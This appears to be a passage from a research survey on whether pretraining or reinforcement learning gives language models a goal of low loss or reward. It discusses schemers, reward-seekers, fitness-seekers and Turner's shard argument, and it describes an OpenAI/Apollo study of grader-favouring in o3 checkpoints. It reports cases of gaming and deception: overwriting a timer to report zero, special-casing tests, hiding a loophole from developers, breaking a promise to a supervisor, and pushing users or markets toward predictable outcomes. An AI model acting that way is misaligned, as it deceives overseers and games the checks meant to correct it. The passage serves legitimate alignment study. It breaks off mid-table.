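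Now suppose the model picks the first token by sampling from its own probabilities and is scored on the token it picked. The continuation follows as before. If the model picks A 90% of the time, its average loss is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 on the first token and 0.9 × 0.056 + 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.120 on the continuation. The total is 0.445, less than half the loss from choosing evenly. Always picking A would reduce it to 0.056.

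Picking A 90% of the time lowers the loss by 0.623 nats, but only 0.255 of that comes from the easier continuation. The other 0.368 comes from choosing the first token more predictably, which lowers this kind of loss whichever token the model favors. If the model also wrote the continuation, it could reach zero loss by producing the same text every time.

Ordinary pretraining uses fixed text. So do supervised fine-tuning on example answers and the usual form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed collection of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text, and reward takes the place of loss. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) points out that training such a model also changes which texts it will have to continue.

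Training can favour A for its easy continuation only if the update also gives A credit for the text that follows. On-policy distillation shows that a method can train a model on its own text without giving this credit. A "student" model writes an answer, and a "teacher" model scores each token by how likely that token is under the teacher. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) derives the standard update, which treats the student's text as fixed while computing the gradient, so each token gets credit only for its own score.

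| Training method | Who writes the text | What a token gets credit for | Can an update favour A for its easy continuation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The corpus | Its own loss | No |
| On-policy distillation, standard form | The model | Its own score | No |
| Reinforcement learning with one reward per answer | The model | The result of the whole answer | Yes, if ease affects the reward |

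A model can still drift into predictable text without this credit. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model teach mathematics to a smaller one. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers ran to the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's own answers reached the limit 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive. Yet even before training, the teacher gave the student's long, repetitive answers higher scores than its other answers, probably because repetition is easy to predict once it has begun.

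The training loss in this failed run settled as smoothly as in another run, with different models, that raised accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%. Excluding answers that hit the length limit from training reduced the problem. Token-by-token updates could have caused the failure by strengthening a habit that the student already had. The model therefore need not have been aiming for text that is easy to predict, although it looks that way from the outside.

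### Preparing for later tokens

In an online discussion of language models, one participant suggested that a model might accept a higher loss on the current token to make the next one easier to predict and, at the extreme, might manipulate people into giving it resources for better predictions. The reply was that this confuses the model's intermediate activations with its output probabilities. Later positions in a transformer can use activations from earlier ones, so the loss on a later token does shape the earlier computation. But the corpus fixes the next token whatever probabilities the model outputs, so those probabilities can't make later tokens easier to predict.

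Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much the first route matters. A network might compute something now only because it will be useful later, which they call pre-caching. Or the features that help with the current token might also help with later ones, which they call breadcrumbs. To distinguish the two, they trained some networks "myopically", blocking the gradients that run from the loss on later tokens to earlier activations.

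The first experiment used a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, the network receives a random number x. Usually it only has to return x, but with probability p it must return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The sum is much easier to produce if the network already computed each sine when the number arrived. With p at 0.01, there is a 90% chance that the network will never need a given sine, yet ordinary training still taught it to store them. Its loss on a normalized scale was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

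The effect was much smaller in natural text. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. Wu and colleagues also trained a network to predict only the current token, using the ordinary model's activations for all earlier tokens, and this network reached 3.26. By this measure, the ordinary model does make the suggested sacrifice, but it gives up only about 0.02 nats on the current token to produce activations that help with later ones. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested.

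Size isn't the only factor. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. In Gemma 2, a language model from Google, they found that the features that best predicted tokens several positions ahead tended to be *less* pre-cached than others, which suggests that this look-ahead is mostly a by-product of predicting the next token. The task also matters. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths carried information about more distant ones.

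Pre-caching helps a network predict whatever text the corpus contains but doesn't change that text, so none of this is on the fourth rung. Similarly, an interpreter who takes notes makes the next sentence easier to translate but doesn't get the speaker to use simpler sentences.

Training on fixed text could reward a network for aiming at low loss in one kind of choice, namely how to use its own computation. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that a capable predictor has to manage its internal resources. To predict what will appear on a website tomorrow, it can't model the entire world, so it needs to pick out the relevant parts. They expect capable predictors to use some planning to do this. An estimate of expected error could help by indicating where more computation would be useful, and gradient descent would then tend to strengthen it. But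 nothing in pretraining rewards extending such choices to the outside world.

### Does training remove the wish or leave it idle?

Some writers go further and argue that training on prediction works against the wish for low loss itself. An online *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism" defines goal-agnostic systems as those with no unconditional preferences about the outside world. Such a system may prefer certain outputs given certain inputs, but it has no preference about what those outputs cause. It can still imitate a character who does care about the results if the prompt calls for one.

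The argument begins with a network trained to predict both a chess player and a player of antichess, a variant in which each side tries to lose its pieces. If a preference for losing pieces influences the network's predictions in an ordinary game, those predictions get worse and training weakens the influence. The preference can survive only if it is limited to antichess. Hardly any preference about the world would fit all of the millions of authors, programs and data logs in the corpus, so each preference would have to depend on context.

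This is a good argument against the idea that a network would always want to win at chess or collect paperclips. It works less well against a wish for low loss, which doesn't conflict with any of the training data. The best way to satisfy that wish is to predict chess moves in chess and antichess moves in antichess.

The *FAQ* distinguishes "wanting to predict well" from merely being the machinery of a good predictor by asking whether the network makes some predictions in order to improve later ones. The network could do this only by biasing an earlier output, perhaps by hiding a signal in a slightly less likely word. That would raise the loss on the earlier token, and the training update would not reward any later benefit. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the number of correct predictions over a whole episode, however, could reward this behaviour.

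The two-token example supports this claim only for behaviour. Assigning 90% to A adds 0.511 nats of loss, so training removes the bias. It may not remove the wish, because a network that had the wish and understood teacher forcing would never bias its predictions in the first place. The pressure to remove unused machinery is more relevant, but nobody has measured how strong it is for such a wish.

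Hubinger and colleagues list more possibilities for what a language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world and "an agent minimizing its cross-entropy loss" (cross-entropy is the loss used in pretraining). They list separately an agent that maximizes its predictive accuracy over the long run. After training, the loss-minimizer would predict what the training data would contain if training were still going on, so it would give A 50%. The long-run agent might give A more than 50% because the text that follows A is easier to predict.

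They also think that predictors pose the easiest inner alignment problem they know of. Inner alignment means getting a network's own goal to match the objective it is trained on. They give the reason Carlsmith reports, that minimizing prediction error is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. A schemer would therefore have little advantage in simplicity over a predictor, though it might have a large one over a network that had to represent "satisfy human preferences".

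The network also needs some notion of where its data comes from, and there are many ways to extend that notion to unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues worry that this could again give deceptive networks an advantage.

Their argument makes scheming less likely in a predictor, but if anything it makes a wish for low loss more likely, since by their account that wish is one of the easiest goals a network could have. It is "easy" in their sense because a network with this goal would be pursuing what its developers trained it to pursue. Whether pretraining gives a network any goal at all is a separate question.

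An early attempt to answer that question, in a forum argument about GPT-2, relied on regularization, which adds a preference for simpler networks to the training objective. A network with enough weights could reach the lowest training loss by memorizing the corpus, so something else has to favour solutions that work on new text. According to the argument, training with regularization might produce a system with the explicit goal of minimizing its expected loss on the current prediction. Such a system might try to bring about future runs that it couldn't distinguish from the current one and in which its loss would be zero.

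A critic replied that the loss is undefined after training, because there is no correct answer to compare the prediction with. He added that acting for the sake of future runs would only raise the loss during training, because predictions don't affect which examples come next. The first objection may not rule out a desire for low loss, since a system could care about the loss it *would* get if the current text were in the training set. But regularization doesn't explain why that desire would arise, because a predictor without a goal can also avoid memorizing the corpus.

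### Predictions that change the data

Many prediction systems influence the data they later train on. A news site that learns to predict clicks also shapes its readers' interests through the articles it shows them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied whether learners in such settings come to exploit their influence. They call an incentive present when a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden when the learner wouldn't acquire that behaviour even with ample capacity and training.

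In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for each number is 0. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting 0 for both gives an average loss of 2 per step, while always predicting 0 for the first and just over 0.5 for the second gives about 1.25.

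Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not use this opportunity and learned to predict honestly. The result often changed when the researchers kept the same loss function but added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner that had made its own later predictions easier had a lower loss at the next comparison, so its weights were copied. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made this more common.

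On a simulated news site, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also made users' interests drift further. The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would shift interests somewhat anyway, and the extra drift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's influence would go to a different learner. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

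Unlike these tests, pretraining on a fixed corpus creates no such incentive. Developers do compare training runs and keep the best ones, much as population-based training does, but as long as they compare models on fixed text, no model can improve its result by making the text easier. If they instead compared models by how well each predicted users it had already influenced, a model could improve its result by making those users more predictable. Text written by earlier models also ends up in later corpora, so a model that made the web more predictable might lower its successor's loss. But the successor's training wouldn't strengthen anything in the earlier model.

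A wish that made no difference in training could still matter in use. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor's outputs never influenced its historical training data, so training neither rewarded nor penalized it for taking its influence into account. If investors ask a model for the price of a stock in a year's time and act on the answer, a forecast of a fall could cause a sell-off that makes the forecast come true. Even a network that cares only about the accuracy of this one prediction would then have a reason to choose a self-fulfilling forecast.

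According to the defence of goal agnosticism, training leaves such predictions unconstrained in principle, but a prompt usually contains enough information to determine how the model should handle them, and different prompts would push the model towards different outcomes. On this view, a network would consistently pick harmful self-fulfilling forecasts only if something already inclined it to. This is plausible for a predictor with no goals, but it assumes that the network has no wish for low loss.

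### After training

When a finished model generates text, each token it picks becomes part of its next input. A model that wanted low loss on the whole passage could therefore choose A more often than A appears in the corpus. To do so deliberately, it would need to recognise that it is writing the text and not just reading it.

Pretrained models show little sign of this ability. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of Llama 3.1 70B's predictions on answers written by its own chat version and by four other chat models. The pretrained version had almost the same entropy on all of them, but the chat version had clearly lower entropy on its own answers. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in chat models of about 70 billion parameters and essentially absent in those of about 2 billion.

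They also followed a 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, through training. The difference was essentially absent after pretraining and appeared after supervised fine-tuning, though only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. DPO extended it to other positions, and reinforcement learning widened it. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both used fixed text, so a model can respond differently to its own writing without having trained on it.

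Part of the explanation is a signal that tracks a form of realized loss. G. and Lindsey found that the network represents how unlikely the latest token was according to its own earlier predictions, and that changing this representation changed the entropy of the next prediction. This is another case of the second rung, and it suggests how entropy could gradually fall without any goal. Training on the assistant's answers makes the model confident when predicting them, so its own answers contain few surprising tokens, which makes it more confident still.

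If pretrained models steered towards predictable text, the entropy of their predictions should fall as they write. In a small test with 20 continuations, the pretrained Llama's entropy stayed roughly flat when researchers sampled directly from its probabilities. Cao, Valiant and Liang's larger study found that entropy rose as models wrote more. Entropy fell when G. and Lindsey made the sampling favour likely tokens, but such sampling makes text more predictable whether or not the network prefers predictable text.

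These results count against strong steering in pretrained models, but small mistakes could accumulate and hide a weak tendency to steer. A more direct test would use passages with two equally common continuations, one of which leads to much more predictable text. Researchers could check whether a model assigns that continuation a probability above 50% when it wrote the preceding text itself, but not when it is reading similar text from the corpus.

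## What do analyses of scheming reply to the shard argument?

Training on fixed text gives a predictor no reason to act on a wish for low loss. Most writers who worry that models will pursue a high score are concerned with a later stage, when reinforcement learning turns the predictor into an agent. They usually accept that training doesn't automatically make reward a model's goal, but they still think reward is a likely goal.

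### Four kinds of model

Carlsmith compares reward-on-the-episode seekers and schemers with two other kinds of model that could do well in training. Suppose developers reward a model for each gold coin it collects during an episode, the period over which training pushes it to perform well. A *training saint* wants gold coins, which is what the developers reward. A *misgeneralized non-training-gamer* has a different goal that earned the same reward in training. For example, it might want gold objects in general if every gold object in training was a coin.

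In a room where gold cupcakes are easier to reach than coins, the model that wants gold objects in general would go for the cupcakes and earn less reward, which would distinguish it from the other three. Those would all collect coins: the training saint because it wants coins, the reward-seeker to get reward, and the schemer to gain power later. Carlsmith compares the training saint to an engineer who wants to build good widgets, and the reward-seeker to one who wants good performance reviews. Both engineers build the same widgets as long as the reviews are accurate.

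Carlsmith writes that most of this analysis also applies to a model trained to minimize next-token prediction error. He discusses "minimize next-token prediction error" as a possible specified goal, and is puzzled that Hubinger thinks it importantly simpler than "reward on the episode". In a pure predictor, however, the training saint and the reward-seeker are hard to tell apart, because the specified goal is accurate prediction and the score measures little else. An argument that favours reward-seekers over training saints is therefore of little use for a network that only predicts text.

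"Reward" can also refer to several things. Developers' systems collect data about what the model did, evaluate the data, store a number and update the weights. These steps normally go together, but a model that valued the data might tamper with a sensor, while one that valued the stored number might edit a database. A model might instead care about the result an evaluation *would* give if it were run. Carlsmith thinks such a model would have a less obvious reason to interfere with the real evaluation. Usually nothing calculates a language model's loss after training, so a finished model that still cared about its loss would probably care about this hypothetical result.

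A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants reward on the current episode, which is a different goal from wanting as much reward as possible over all time. Training can distinguish the two goals only if episodes affect each other. Suppose a model cheats on a task and then, in a separate episode, can earn reward by honestly reporting that it cheated. It will confess if it wants reward on the current episode, but if it wants reward over all time, it may keep quiet so that developers don't close the loophole, and earn less reward on that episode as a result. Pretraining on a fixed corpus gives a network no comparable choice between low loss now and low loss later.

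### Why single out reward?

Carlsmith's report cites Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which set out the shard argument. Carlsmith accepts its central point that reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded actions more likely but leaves open what goals, if any, the model acquires. He concludes that "training will produce a reward-seeker" is a substantive hypothesis that needs evidence. He still gives this hypothesis extra weight, for two reasons.

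One reply is that wanting reward does lead to highly rewarded behaviour, especially in a model that understands its training. Another is that developers can often detect and penalize goals that don't always lead to high reward. If a model is curious, for example, they can put it in situations where exploring earns little reward. Training would then weaken its curiosity, whereas a model that wanted reward would stop exploring.

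Penalizing curiosity removes some competing motivations, but it doesn't favour reward-seekers over training saints. Both would pass every such test if the grader were accurate. If the grader sometimes rejected correct work, the saint would lose points that the reward-seeker could avoid losing. Carlsmith's case is therefore strongest where developers reward something slightly different from what they want.

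It also depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. He compares a low-slack process to a financial firm that dismisses anyone whose profits fall behind, and a high-slack process to one where employees can drink martinis at lunch. The shard argument's human evidence is that many people would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them pleasant experiences, even though dopamine reinforces much of what they do. Carlsmith replies that this reward system seems to leave people a lot of slack, because they could get much more pleasure by aiming at it directly but face little pressure to do so. A training process that penalized every shortfall in reward might produce different motives.

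He tentatively guesses that pretraining leaves less slack than reinforcement learning. A wish for low loss gives a predictor no advantage, so less slack would only make any disadvantage of the wish matter more.

Carlsmith makes a similar estimate of the extra computation a schemer would need. In his example, a network can perform 10,000 sequential steps of computation, and a schemer needs ten of them, or 0.1% of the steps available for the task, to work out that it should do well in training. A predictor that had to reason from "I want low loss" to "I should predict this word accurately" would also use some steps. A reader commenting on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that slow reasoning can put a way of thinking at a disadvantage only by lowering reward, in which case it is part of ordinary selection.

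A network could avoid repeating this reasoning by storing the conclusion. But Carlsmith notes that once a stored conclusion such as "do well in training" drives good behaviour, gradient descent might keep it and discard the goal that led to it. A predictor could lose a wish for low loss in the same way and keep only the habit of predicting accurately.

### How far is reward from a model's existing motives?

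Shard theory's proponents argue that training extends existing computations more easily than it builds unrelated ones. Carlsmith's analysis describes how training could still easily make reward a model's goal. A capable model will probably represent the reward process anyway, because it needs to understand its situation. Training might then only need to add a pointer to that representation.

Carlsmith suggests, using the example of pleasure and wabi-sabi, that such a pointer adds little complexity. If concepts were entries in a database, with "pleasure" at 15 and "wabi-sabi" at 125,355, their binary addresses would have 4 and 17 digits, a difference of 13 bits. He doubts that anyone should rely on this picture, and he finds it unclear how pointing to a concept differs from representing it directly.

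The pointer argument answers the objection that reward is too complicated to be a goal. It doesn't explain why a network would end up with a pointer to reward in particular, because a pointer to "gold coins" or "working programs" would be about as simple.

Carlsmith considers which goals are closest to a model's existing motives. Training on human feedback may first give a model a motive close to "human approval". Once the model learns how its reward is produced, a fairly small change might redirect this motive towards the judgements of human raters, or of the reward model that imitates them. Carlsmith is less confident about this than about the corresponding claim for training saints. A model that doesn't yet understand its training may have no concept of the reward process for its motives to be directed at.

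He also doubts that real models will have a separate "goal slot" whose contents training could swap. He expects a tangle of heuristics, impulses and patterns of attention, much as shard theory's proponents describe an agent. If early training has directed this tangle at things within the episode, redirecting it to something similar that earns more reward should be easier than turning it into a plan for gaining power years later.

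This is a good reason to expect reward-seekers sooner than schemers, but it is at least as good a reason to expect training saints. In Carlsmith's examples, a model that collected round gold things comes to collect gold coins, and a model with a slightly wrong idea of honesty acquires a better one. Someone who accepts the shard argument could agree with all of this.

Gradient descent must also reach the new motive through small changes that each raise the reward. Carlsmith imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and thinks a tiny change to his synapses couldn't make him care mainly about the distant future. He doesn't treat this as decisive, because people have used similar reasoning to argue that eyes couldn't evolve, and they were wrong.

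He describes one route that avoids the difficulty. A long-term drive might arise among many others and cause a model to reason a little about how to score well. Once that reasoning works, gradient descent can devote more and more of the model's resources to it, because each increase raises the reward. This resembles the gradual-amplification hypothesis and depends on the same condition as the growth of a loss-tracking circuit, but it starts with a drive that already affects choices instead of an error signal.

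### One goal for every context

In 2026, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argued that reward is one of several goals that training might favour for the same reasons. It calls a motive fit if the motive tends to survive training and so influence what the model does in deployment. Actions lead to reward, reward leads to reinforcement, and reinforcement gives the motive behind the actions more influence later. A *fitness-seeker* wants that later influence, or something shortly before it in the chain, such as reward, while a schemer wants something that the influence would bring about.

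A model could also score well with a *kludge*, a collection of narrower motives that together produce the right behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives two examples of such motives, writing special answers for test cases and flattering the user. It points out that the best versions of all three lead to the same behaviour in training, so reward alone can't determine which one training produces.

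Redwood Research suggests that fitness-seekers have an advantage over kludges because a single goal applies in every context, and training may reinforce a widely used pattern of thought more often. Fitness-seekers may also have an advantage over schemers, which need extra circuitry to check whether seeking reward still serves their long-term goal. Seeking reward always serves that goal during training, so circuitry for acting when it doesn't would never be used and might degrade.

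The argument about context uses the shard theorists' own mechanism, reinforcement of whatever computation was active. The size of the effect can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose reinforcement learning covers ten equally common kinds of task. Each of ten narrow motives is active in a different kind, and a wish for reward is active in all ten. All the motives start with no influence, and a unit of gain has the same effect for each. Gradient descent then strengthens the wish for reward ten times as fast as each narrow motive, so the wish supplies 10/11, or 91%, of the influence in every task.

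That advantage is fragile because working out what a grader wants may be harder than following a rule made for one kind of task. If a unit of gain has only a fifth as much effect on the wish for reward, that wish's final share drops to 29%. The wish would also get less reinforcement if the narrow motives developed first and already earned most of the available reward.

The argument is even weaker for a pure predictor. Its only task is to predict the next token, so a habit of accurate prediction applies in as many contexts as a desire for low loss would.

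Another kind of fitness-seeker comes closer to what a wish for low loss would be in pretraining. In basic policy-gradient training, the reinforcement of an action at time t depends on its return, the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about this sum for the action it is choosing. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discount, the return equals that reward, so this model behaves exactly like a reward-on-the-episode seeker. If rewards arrive at several points, the two seekers can behave differently.

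In pretraining, a network's choice of output probabilities gets credit only for the loss on one token, so the corresponding goal would be low loss on that token. Redwood Research considers it somewhat less plausible that a model would seek return on the action when an action is a single token, because the model can do only so much computation per token. It adds that the model could store most of its reasoning about return instead of repeating it explicitly every time. But then, as with Carlsmith's stored conclusion, the habit might persist without the goal.

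Redwood Research regards fitness-seekers as plausible but far from certain. Developers can also make other motives score better. In inoculation prompting, for example, the training prompt permits the model to exploit flaws in the scoring, so a model that simply follows instructions doesn't score lower than one that wants reward. A later Redwood Research piece, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes current models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

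### What does "training selects for low loss" mean?

Carlsmith and Redwood Research both rely at some points on the idea that gradient descent tends to find whatever would score well. A proponent of the shard argument attacked this idea in an online discussion connected with Carlsmith's report. He said people often describe an algorithm in English, such as a collection of heuristics for predicting text, and then think of another that sounds as if it would get a lower loss, such as working out on every prediction what would minimize the loss. They then conclude that training favors the second algorithm.

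He thought that loss doesn't constrain training nearly so tightly. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, because more training would be a poor use of computing power. Stronger evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from the output probabilities of a larger one. The small network can reach a substantially lower loss this way than if it is trained from scratch on the data until it stops improving. So its weights could represent a better solution than the one ordinary training found.

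A defender of the scheming analysis replied that training certainly puts strong pressure on a model to do well, but no strong pressure on it to *try* to do well. An aligned model can perform well without thinking about training at all. He would treat good performance as a constraint and ask which of the networks that satisfy it are easiest for gradient descent to produce. One could equally hold that ease fixed and ask which network gets the lowest loss.

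The proponent objected that nobody knows that gradient descent selects on this combination of loss and preferences in the sense the argument needs. He also asked what "training selects for low-loss algorithms" predicts, beyond each update reducing the loss in the locally steepest direction. Another participant suggested he meant that an algorithm that reasons about training might get a low loss if a network had it, but gradient descent might have no natural way of building it. The proponent agreed that this was roughly one of his points.

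Both sides agreed that a network can achieve low loss without wanting it. They disagreed about how strongly the fact that a loss-seeker would do well suggests that training will produce one. Distillation shows that this fact is weak evidence on its own, because a network can be under strong pressure to lower its loss and still have no path to a better solution. Carlsmith's notion of slack therefore leaves out part of the problem. The inference is much safer when someone can describe the path, such as when a model already follows a policy occasionally and earns more reward each time it does.

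### Turner's revision

Turner has since withdrawn one of the arguments he made in 2022. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to develop early in reinforcement learning to become a system's main goal, and that a system wouldn't know about reward at that stage. Similarly, people come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. He was thinking mostly of robots that start from scratch, and noted at the time that he hadn't analysed what would happen with a pretrained language model.

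Language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins. By Turner's own reasoning, a model may therefore have thoughts about reward, and training can reinforce them when they lead to rewarded actions. This greatly weakens the part of the shard argument that depends on when a model learns about reward. This reply doesn't assume that training favors simple goals or that gradient descent searches for the highest-scoring model.

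He gives two other reasons why he now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he used to. Models read many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward, and a model that sees itself as a clever AI may act the same way. It also seems easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, by telling it to or by training it on examples.

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't *spontaneously* turn a system into a reward optimizer. He has said he would be wrong if a published result showed a system that, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks, chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The preference would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on demonstrations of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example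 by changing the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

Another prediction is about what causes the preference. To refute it, researchers would need to meet all these conditions and also give evidence that the preference didn't come from stories about AI. For instance, they could reproduce the result in a model that had never read about AI, or show that the preference remains after they remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AIs.

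The requirement to influence the signal makes this test stricter than the definition of a reward optimizer in *Reward is not the optimization target*. A coding agent that always wrote special answers for the tests instead of a working program might meet that definition, but Turner would classify its behaviour as specification gaming, meaning an unintended way of getting a high score.

The boundary isn't always clear. In one case raised in discussion, a model told to minimize a program's running time overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. One participant thought this looked like an attack on the reward, while another regarded the timer as an input to the reward function, much like a camera. Turner also warns that a model's written reasoning can't settle whether it wants reward. "To get higher reward, I should do X" might reflect a desire for reward or for something reward would help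 it get, but it might also be a phrase copied from stories about AI or a loose way of saying "to do well".

His prediction could therefore hold even if models became very determined to satisfy their graders, or if a weaker preference gradually developed. A note added to the essay in 2023 limits its argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which reinforce actions directly without using a learned model of the environment to plan. Developers train language models with such methods, so the prediction applies to these models.

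### What the replies assume about loss

These replies were mostly written with reward in mind. Several of their assumptions fail when the score is the loss on a fixed text.

| Assumption | Where the replies use it | Pretraining on fixed text | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a concept of its score | The pointer argument and Turner's revision | Develops as the model reads about machine learning | Usually present from the start |
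| The model has situational awareness | Carlsmith's reward-seeker | Uncertain | Likely in capable models |
| Outputs affect the score | The claim that reward-seekers do well | Each prediction affects its own loss, but not the text or later losses | Yes |
| Seeking the score can beat doing the task | The case for reward-seekers over training saints | Almost never | Yes, if the grader makes mistakes |
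| One goal can replace many | The case for fitness-seekers over kludges | No, since prediction is already one task | Yes, if training covers many kinds of task |

Situational awareness is the hardest to judge. Carlsmith separates general knowledge, such as how developers train language models, from knowledge that "I am this model, and this is my training". Pretraining teaches a network plenty of general knowledge, but it is unclear whether a concept of itself would help it predict text. In one sentence of his report, Carlsmith tells any model trying to predict that sentence that it is a language model in training, and he invents details about the company and server. He doesn't know what a model should conclude from this. A network could predict the sentence well by treating it as something a person wrote. Later training teaches models to describe themselves as AI systems, though Carlsmith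 notes that a model might at first learn this only as the expected answer to a question.

Even a network that understood its situation during pretraining would gain nothing from wanting low loss. The pointer argument implies that such a desire would be easy to form, and the nearness argument suggests that it might be only a small change from a habit of accurate prediction, but neither explains why gradient descent would make that change. The desire could still appear as a by-product, or persist because it did as well in training as the alternatives, but these replies don't make either outcome much more likely.

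In reinforcement learning, all five assumptions can hold at once. Pretraining supplies the concept of a score, and an imperfect grader makes that concept useful. The replies are much stronger here and have some experimental support. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that a model's tendency to side with the grader trended upward during reinforcement learning.

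Even so, the replies predict a desire for reward, which need not grow out of the network's estimate of its token loss. That estimate is a poor guide to whether a grader will accept the finished answer. A network that seeks reward would find it more useful to estimate its success at the task, as Xu and colleagues' value neurons seem to do before reinforcement learning begins. If training does amplify a self-monitoring signal into a motive, it is more likely to start from an estimate of task success than from an estimate of token loss.

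## Has reward-directed behaviour been seen to grow during training?

The closest evidence so far that reward-directed behaviour can grow gradually comes from a July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. A model that follows an accurate grader behaves just like one that follows its developers, so the researchers changed what models believed about the grader to tell the two apart.

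### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

The researchers use a language model to write about 4,600 documents, including news articles, style guides and academic papers, about an automated grader that gives higher scores to a certain style of code. A second set of the same size describes another authority, such as the users, with the opposite preference. They then train the model they want to test on both sets by ordinary next-token prediction. The documents describe what each authority favours but never show an AI system acting on it, so the model can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

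One of the styles is whether a Python program builds a list in a single line, called a comprehension, or in a loop of several lines. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Both copies then solve the same programming problems. If the first writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A general tendency to write comprehensions would raise both rates and mostly cancel out. A gap of zero is ambiguous, since the model could be ignoring both the grader and users or giving them equal weight.

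The documents include a rival authority because when early versions covered only one, models applied its preference to the others. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

A rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further, so the researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds. In the example, this is ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.4/0.6), or about 1.25. They repeated the procedure with two other style choices, one between single and double quotation marks and one between two ways of handling errors. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU regulation.

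### Models with known aims

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps always favoured the authority each version had learned to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

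The results were less clear on three other coding evaluations, where the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader over users. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the extra training moved it towards users on all four evaluations, though usually not far enough to reverse the preference. The method therefore seems more reliable for measuring a change in one model's preference than for establishing which authority it favours, and the question of growth is about change. But these versions came from a fairly small amount of supervised training, and a preference that forms over a long reinforcement learning run might respond differently.

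What a model recalls also depends on whom it favours. After training on both sets of documents, the leadership-pleasing version correctly reported EU law's preference only 27% of the time, while the same starting model trained on the EU documents alone did so every time. A closer analysis of the answers about EU law found that 18% recalled both preferences and then gave the leadership's anyway. A gap can therefore come from what a model recalls as well as from how it uses that information.

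### Four checkpoints of o3

OpenAI trained o3, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities before giving it any safety training. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from this stage. From each checkpoint they trained 36 further copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour trended upward against all three rivals. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed much less. If reinforcement learning had simply made the model more responsive to any authority in the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

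The figures below give the probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
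| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For the three pairs without the grader, the corresponding averages were 0.623, 0.835 and 0.980, so the control gaps weren't perfectly flat. The probabilities account for the limited number of answers sampled, but not for variation between training runs. The increase is convincing on average but clearly not universal, and the researchers don't know why it was weaker on some tasks.

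They then applied the method to honesty. In one test, a model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but can get it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
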